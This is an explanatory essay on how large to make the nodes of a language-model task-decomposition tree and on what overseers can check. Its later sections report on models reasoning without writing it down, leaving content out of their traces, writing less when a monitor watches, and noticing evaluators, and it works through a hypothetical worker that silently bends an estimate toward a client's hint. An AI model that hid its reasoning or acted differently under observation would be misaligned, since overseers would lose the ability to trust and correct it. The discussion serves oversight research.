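Models got most moves right almost every time but failed consistently on a few. Their usual mistake was losing or adding a piece when writing out a long block of identical pieces. Once n reached 12, OpenAI's o4-mini got some moves wrong more than half the time, too often for voting to help. Each later worker saw only the resulting position, so none could correct an earlier mistake.

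Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to make some nodes larger. If the one-move answers disagreed, the system asked workers to predict eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before. It then voted on what these longer predictions gave for the next move. The results for o4-mini were:

| Pieces on each side | Moves | Success with one-move nodes and voting | Success with longer predictions |
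|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

Starting earlier can make a hard move easier. On its hardest move with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when that move came first, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

The improvement required many more tokens. At n = 13, o4-mini used about 7 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for one-move nodes with voting. The system could also miss a hard move if all the one-move samples gave the same wrong answer, because it then did not generate the longer predictions. To prevent this on the largest puzzles, Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 one-move samples per step.

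Different models mostly failed on different moves, so a mixture of models might also have helped, and the best node size depends on the worker. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar point and leaves open what the best subtask size is and how it changes with model size.

In most of Pushkin and Abbé's tests, one-move nodes did better than letting the model make as many moves as it chose before handing over. The exception was GPT-5.2 on the larger puzzles, which did better when it chose the number of moves and made bigger nodes. Both GPT-5.2 and o4-mini ran at low reasoning effort, and higher effort might have changed which steps were hard.

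### What happens when questions share a node

A node can also be too large because it contains several questions that need separate thought. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* by putting several unrelated questions in the same prompt. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three when asked alone. Because a model could pass all three times by luck, they measured accuracy on single questions again in separate runs.

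Models became less accurate as prompts included more questions, and the drop was larger than their error rates on single questions would predict. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when a prompt contained ten science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Most answers used less than a quarter of the available space, so a full context window wasn't the cause.

The models were thinking less about each question. With k questions in the prompt, the reasoning on each one shrank to roughly k^−0.54 of what it received alone. This exponent is the median across seven open models and several datasets:

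- With 4 questions, each gets 4^−0.54 of its original reasoning, or about 47%.
- With 10 questions, each gets 10^−0.54, or about 29%. All ten together get less than three times as much reasoning as one question would alone.

The exponent ranged from −0.88 to −0.04. The newest open model in the study, Qwen3.8 27B, had a median of only −0.15, so with ten questions it did about 71% as much reasoning on each as it would on a single question. Later models may therefore lose much less reasoning per question. Li and colleagues didn't measure how Claude Opus 5 divided its reasoning among the questions.

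Accuracy fell most on hard questions because they needed a larger share of their usual reasoning, although they didn't lose a larger share of it. Suppose an easy question gets 1,000 tokens of reasoning when asked alone and needs 250, while a hard one gets 8,000 and needs 6,000. With four questions in the prompt, the easy one still gets 470 tokens, which is enough, but the hard one gets about 3,800 and probably fails.

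To test whether shorter reasoning could cause such failures, Li and colleagues asked each question on its own but cut the reasoning off at the length it had reached when the question was part of a group. Accuracy fell in the same pattern but by more, probably because the cut was abrupt. But on two sets of questions that needed little reasoning, grouping usually did no harm and often improved accuracy.

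Li and colleagues call a question *fragile* if a model fails it when it is asked in a group. For a given model, the same questions tended to be fragile at every group size, with a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation between different models was only 0.24. Someone who changes the model used in a tree therefore can't assume that the same subquestions will still need their own nodes.

This suggests grouping the robust questions and leaving the fragile ones alone or in small groups. Doing so saved 43% of tokens on average, with no loss of accuracy. The averages for GPQA-Diamond show the difference from random groups:

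| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of six, all models | −10.5 points | −61% |
| Groups based on measured fragility, all models | +0.2 points | −33% |
| Random groups of six, Claude Opus 5 | −0.9 points | −18% |
| Groups based on measured fragility, Claude Opus 5 | −0.4 points | −24% |

Measuring fragility beforehand means running each question several times, both alone and in groups, so the saving is most useful for questions that recur. Li and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict fragility from the wording of a new question. It saved 31% of tokens on average across the datasets, but only 9% on GPQA-Diamond. For Claude Opus 5, it saved almost nothing and lost 2 points.

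The experiment used independent questions of the same type, so its results apply most directly to a node that would otherwise combine several leaves of a tree. It did not test how a model divides its reasoning among steps that depend on one another.

### Letting the model choose the split

In these experiments, people set the limits on node size, but *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) left much of that choice to the model. Its system stores a long input as a variable in a Python environment. The model at the root is given little more than the input's length and opening words. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on any piece that needs interpretation. A short loop can make thousands of such calls, so the root doesn't have to write out every subquestion.

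Zhang and colleagues compared four versions, with GPT-5 at the root and GPT-5-mini as the first level of workers:

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no further calls | One level of calls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code base | 24 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 |
| Labelling and counting entries in a list | 44 | 36 | 56 | 58 |
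| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 76 |

On the first two tasks, the input often didn't fit in GPT-5's context, and storing it outside the model produced nearly all the improvement. Calls to other workers mattered more on the last two tasks, where almost every entry needed a judgement and keyword searches weren't enough. On the pairs task, three levels cost an average of $0.39 per question, compared with $0.16 for GPT-5 alone.

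Deeper trees helped only if the model could write reliable code. With Qwen3-Coder as both root and worker, the score on the counting task fell from 48 with one level of calls to 26 with two. The model often made syntax errors, and its workers had more chances to make them in a deeper tree.

Another test used problems made of many parts that depend on one another. Here, Zhang and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5.2 hints about how to divide each problem:

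| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Own split | Split with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26% | 6% | 32% |
| Computer science | 40% | 11% | 46% |
| Chemistry | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Logic | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Chess | 37% | 93% | 99% |

The large improvements in chess and logic may come partly from the ability to run code. In maths and computer science, results got much worse when the model organised the work itself, but adding hints raised them above their original level. These results address a gap left by the Towers of Hanoi experiment and qualify the earlier finding that a strong answering model matters more than a strong planner.

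Training may improve a model's splits. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded examples from unrelated tasks, and its scores within this system rose by a median of 28%. Two later papers, *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), study models that can open a fresh context for a subproblem while reasoning. Only the answer returns to the parent context, much as in a decomposition tree.

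*D-CORE* instead trains a model to divide the work within one chain, because Qwen3 reasoning models seldom split requests that involved several turns of tool use. They repeatedly reconsidered the problem in long traces without planning its parts, which the paper calls *lazy reasoning*.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model received a request and a correct sequence of tool calls, which it used to divide the request into subtasks. It solved these one by one, and software joined the pieces into a single trace for the model to learn from. Training on these traces made the model's reasoning too uniform, so the second stage used reinforcement learning with an added reward that encouraged the model to reflect again.

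In *D-CORE*, training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multi-turn tool tasks from 33% to 64%, and the share of its errors that involved lazy reasoning fell from 45% to 6%. A specialised model of the same size without long reasoning still did better, at 69%. Much of the benefit depended on the correct tool calls supplied during training. Without them or any worked examples, the model's splits succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 93% with both. *D-CORE* therefore shows that a model can learn to split tasks into parts itself, provided it has good solutions to learn from.

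### Choosing a node size for 120 rooms

Suppose a hotel wants to paint 120 rooms and needs the total wall area. A tree gives each node a batch of rooms and adds up the results, and the total is right only if every batch is. Assume that:

- A worker gets the first room in its batch wrong 0.1% of the time. Each room already in its context adds 0.02 percentage points to this rate.
- In 0.5% of nodes, misleading instructions cause a shared error, for example about whether to subtract the windows.
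- A single chain avoids this risk.

The square-root rule gives √(2 × 0.5/0.02), or about 7 rooms per node. Now take a steadier worker, such as a better reasoning model, whose error rate grows only a tenth as fast with context. Its best size is about 22. The table shows how often the total is right with one answer per node, and with votes that continue until one answer leads by three:

| Rooms per node | First worker, one answer | First worker, voting | Steadier worker, one answer | Steadier worker, voting |
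|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 49% | 55% |
| 8 | 76% | 93% | 82% | 93% |
| 24 | 66% | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| 40 | 55% | 96% | 83% | 98% |
| 120 (single chain) | 21% | 2% | 77% | 97% |

Voting favors larger nodes here. It removes most of the slips from a crowded context but can't correct misleading instructions, so the tree does better with fewer sets of instructions. The first worker should handle about 8 rooms without voting and about 24 with it. At 24 rooms, voting takes about 3.5 answers per node.

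The 2% in the last row is a worst case, because it assumes that all wrong totals match. With the steadier worker, a vote among single chains does almost as well as the best tree and doesn't require anyone to design a split.

Small nodes are best when the next worker needs only a few exact values, as in the Towers of Hanoi, or when errors rise quickly as the context fills. Larger nodes are better when instructions are hard to write, when a mistake becomes visible only a few steps later, or when the worker can reliably correct its own mistakes.

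The nodes can also differ in size. Suppose a few of the rooms are attics with sloping ceilings, which take much longer to work out. Giving an attic its own node adds another set of instructions, which lowers reliability by about 0.5 points. This is worthwhile if sharing a node would raise the attic's error rate by more than that. For Claude Opus 5, putting a science question in a prompt with nine others raised its error rate by about 7 points, 14 times as much.

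## What an overseer can check in a tree and in a long trace

The best node sizes so far are those that make the fewest errors. Another reason to split a task is that a tree can produce an answer whose steps a person can inspect. One large node may be right more often than the ten small ones it replaces, but give an *overseer* (whoever has to decide whether to trust the answer) less to check.

### Ten nodes replaced by one

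Here is a subtree of ten nodes, which extends the paint example to the whole cost of the job:

- What will it cost to have the bedroom painted? ($390)
  - How many litres of paint do two coats need? (6)
    - How many square metres of wall are there to paint? (30)
      - What is the total area of the four walls? (35)
      - What area do the door and the window take up? (5)
    - How many square metres does a litre cover? (10)
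  - What does a litre cost? ($15)
  - What will the labour cost? ($300)
    - How many hours will a painter need? (10)
    - What does a painter charge per hour? ($30)

The argument that stronger workers make trees harder to inspect has three premises:

1. As workers improve, it pays to merge small nodes into larger ones.
2. After a merger, the intermediate answers survive only in one worker's trace.
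3. A trace is harder to check than separate questions and answers.

The bedroom example supports the first premise. A person who had the prices could answer all ten questions in a few minutes, so a current model can easily do the job in one node. Merging the nodes removes nine handoffs, but a builder who needs the record can keep all ten and pay for the extra calls.

The second premise is nearly true. The tree leaves ten records, each with a question, the material the worker received and an answer. The single node leaves its answer of $390 and a reasoning trace, which customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can't read in raw form. The parent could also ask the worker to list its nine intermediate answers, but the list might not show how the worker reached $390.

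We can test the third premise by supposing that the homeowner has also said she expects to pay about $300. A single worker that has read this might estimate 7 hours, which brings the total to exactly $300, without mentioning her guess. Seven hours looks reasonable, so a reader of the trace would find nothing wrong. In the tree, the worker that estimates the hours has not seen the $300 figure.

Stated reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from two properties a reader can judge more directly. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the trace, and *coverage* is whether it contains all the reasoning the answer needed. The 7-hour trace is legible and appears to have full coverage, since its sums lead to $300, but it isn't faithful.

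### The case for supervising steps

Ought put the supervision of steps into practice in 2023, when models were weak enough that tasks had to be split anyway. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) gave a reason for supervising steps beyond the familiar risk that a model judged only on its final output learns to manipulate its judges. Overseers can't check the outcome of a long-range forecast in time, so they have to judge it by its assumptions and evidence.

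They instead checked the output of each step. They began with a simple split, ran it on examples with known answers, and used a viewer that recorded the input and output of every model call. One task was to describe the placebo used in a medical trial. When the answer was wrong, the developer could see whether the model had picked the wrong section of the paper or misread the right one. The developer then repaired the faulty step, often by splitting it further.

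| Task | Accuracy with a simpler program | Accuracy after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a trial's placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Judging whether participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The developer always had the correct answers, so these results show that separate steps help someone who knows an answer is wrong find out why. An overseer checking the answer to a hard question first has to find out whether it is wrong.

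Reppert and colleagues expected training on outcomes to overtake the supervision of steps on performance, unless people built better tools for supervision. This has largely happened with reasoning models, which learn mostly from whether their final answers are right. But Reppert and colleagues also expected supervision to become more practical as models got more reliable at individual steps. Better workers do make a tree of small nodes easier to run, though builders now have less reason to run one.

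An overseer still has to check how separate steps fit together. In a 2022 study that Reppert and colleagues summarise, Press and colleagues found that when a model could answer every subquestion of a question, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. Current models probably do much better. Even so, an overseer can't verify the single node's total by asking the worker the nine smaller questions separately, even if every answer is right, because the worker may have used different numbers, or combined them differently, when it produced the total.

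### Measuring faithfulness in 2023

The experiment that tested whether splitting makes reasoning more faithful also dates from 2023. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of getting one model to write out its steps:

- *Chain of thought*: the model reasons step by step in one call.
- *Decomposition in one context*: the model writes subquestions and answers them, still in one call.
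- *Decomposition with isolated contexts*: the model writes subquestions, and a fresh call answers each one without seeing the original question. A final call sees the original question and all the subanswers.

The last of these is close to a decomposition tree but has only one level of workers. The model shared its base with Claude 1.3 and had no training in long reasoning. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets covering general knowledge, school science and common misconceptions.

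Nobody could observe the model's actual reasoning, so the researchers tested it indirectly. In one test, they cut the written steps short at every possible point and had the model answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after reading a fifth of the steps, the rest probably didn't matter. The researchers plotted how often the model gave its final answer against the share of steps it had read. The score is roughly the area above that curve, so a higher score means the model needed more of the steps.

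In another test, the researchers planted a mistake in one step, let the model continue from there, and recorded how often the final answer changed. In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked what the model thought. The researchers never saw the suggestion mentioned in the written reasoning, so a fall in accuracy meant that something outside the stated steps had influenced the answer.

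| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Decomposition, isolated contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Score when steps are cut short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that change after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

Answering subquestions in isolation lowered accuracy by about 4 points but scored best on all three tests of faithfulness. Part of the drop came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated such a subquestion unchanged and again got no answer.

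The middle column matters most for the merged node. Asking one worker to list its subquestions and answers kept nearly all the accuracy and made the final answer depend more on the written steps. But the user's suggestion influenced the worker more than it did with an ordinary chain of thought. So the bedroom worker's neat list of nine intermediate answers could still contain the 7 hours.

Isolation didn't remove the effect of the suggestion entirely, probably because the calls that wrote the subquestions and chose the final answer still saw it. A subtler bias, in which every worked example had the answer A, made little difference to any of the methods.

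These figures come from one model on fairly easy questions, so they can't show how large the differences would be with reasoning models. The results of the planted-mistake test would also need a different interpretation. A worker that notices the mistake and corrects it gives the same answer as before, so the test would count it as ignoring its own reasoning. Training has encouraged reasoning models to check their work, so a low score might be a sign of competence. The test with a suggested answer carries over better, because a worker has no good reason to follow the suggestion without mentioning it.

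### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

If a worker does part of its reasoning without writing it down, nobody can check that part by reading the trace. Until recently, there was a technical reason to expect this to stay rare on hard problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that standard designs can't reason through many steps without writing, for the same reason that models failed after about six additions when they had to answer immediately.

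Experiments with hints fit this explanation. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports on eleven models that received hints about the answers to questions. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When using a hint required a calculation, they had to write the calculation out, so the trace showed that they had used the hint. The homeowner's $300 is a simple hint, which a model can use without showing it in the trace.

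But models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, measured this with maths problems. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty and don't translate directly into numbers of dependent steps, because a student may spend much of the 40 minutes looking for an idea.

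The bedroom estimate would take a person far less than 40 minutes. Although budgeting differs from competition maths, a worker of this kind could plausibly return $390 after a trace that contains none of the nine intermediate answers.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied where the change comes from by tracking two abilities: how much a model can solve without a trace, and how well it can control the content of its trace. The first ability improved as *perplexity* fell. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and developers try to lower it during a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Some changes in architecture also improved the first ability. Control over the trace could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models.

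Wang, Low and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for what an overseer wants to know, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. It also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped transformer*, a design that passes its internal state through the same layers several times. A model built this way can do more sequential computation before it has to write anything, which weakens the technical reason for expecting visible reasoning.

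Models have also become better at controlling their traces. In March 2026, OpenAI gave models instructions such as avoiding certain words while reasoning, and they struggled to comply, especially when they reasoned for longer. By December, UK AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and UK AISI gave no figures for how often models omit such content in ordinary use. OpenAI's own tests offer a hint about ordinary use, since its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

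*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, described reading traces as promising but possibly fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at UK AISI, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

Developers may be able to slow this down. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, all else being equal, they prefer designs that need a trace for serial reasoning. It does not recommend that companies publish raw traces, because public scrutiny might push them to train models to write presentable traces instead of faithful ones. If companies keep traces private for this reason, most people who build trees may be unable to read them.

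Training can also make traces more useful to monitors. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards traces for having high mutual information with the model's output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful, for instance because training had compressed them, and monitoring improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged traces. These results suggest that the decline depends partly on how models are trained. They don't show that the method would recover reasoning that a much stronger model never needs to write.

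### Letting a machine read the trace

Defenders of large nodes can reply that the length of a trace hardly matters if a machine reads it. A person reading 250 words a minute needs 80 minutes for a 20,000-word trace, while a model needs seconds. OpenAI's study *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors detect misbehaviour better when they read traces than when they see only actions, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released most of the test data in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* so that others could repeat the measurements.

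This is good evidence against the third premise in cases where length is the only problem, because a node that writes more gives an automated monitor more evidence. But the study also found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and its monitors looked for misbehaviour, which can be easier to detect than an honest mistake. A monitor built on the same model as the worker may also fail to flag the 7-hour estimate, since models share many errors.

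*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for this kind of oversight, one of which is that the monitor catches the harm. It treats them as a chain that fails if any link does, much like a tree in which every node must be right. It proposes a separate indicator for each link so that a developer can see where monitoring first broke down.

A machine can also read the records of a tree. It can check ten questions and answers even faster than one long trace, and it can read each small node's trace too. Fast machine reading therefore removes one advantage of trees over single nodes. The only advantage it gives single nodes is that a tree needs more separate checks, each of which can raise a false alarm. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound answers, it will raise at least one false alarm in 18% of sound ten-node subtrees. Ought's study of film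 reviews had a similar problem, because one sceptical judge could defeat an argument for a true claim.

### Knowing what each worker knew

The best defense of trees is that an overseer of isolated nodes has a complete record of what each worker received. The worker who estimated the hours was given the room's dimensions and the number of coats, and nothing about $300. The overseer can confirm this from the record without trusting anything the worker wrote.

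Small questions are also easier to answer again. The overseer can multiply 6 by $15 and add $300 on a calculator, or ask two painters how long the job takes. Neither check uses a trace. With the single node, an overseer who doubts the total must first work out which number to check.

A strong worker can weaken this protection by guessing the question at the root. Someone who asks how many hours two coats of paint would take in a small bedroom is probably planning a budget and hoping for a low figure. A worker that infers this may lower its estimate, even though nobody told it about the budget. This example doesn't show how often models do this inside trees, but they do sometimes draw conclusions about who is reading. In one test before its release, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

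The risk depends on the subquestion. A worker can't infer a budget from "What is 14 times 2.5?", but larger nodes need more background, which reveals the purpose. The splitter can also pass on the homeowner's guess by accident. If it asks "Could a painter finish this in 7 hours?", the worker has received the $300 figure in another form. An overseer can at least detect this by reading the subquestions, if they are short.

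Isolated workers, like a single merged node, can reason without writing it down. The trace of the worker who estimates the hours may contain only the number 10. But that worker's hidden reasoning affects one number, which the overseer can compare with a second estimate, while hidden reasoning in the merged node can affect all the numbers.

This suggests choosing where to split by whether a step can be checked by recomputing it, rather than by counting errors. The wall area, the litres and the final sum can share a node because anyone can recompute them. The hours are a judgement that the homeowner's guess could sway, so they should have their own node, with the $300 left out and the question worded neutrally.
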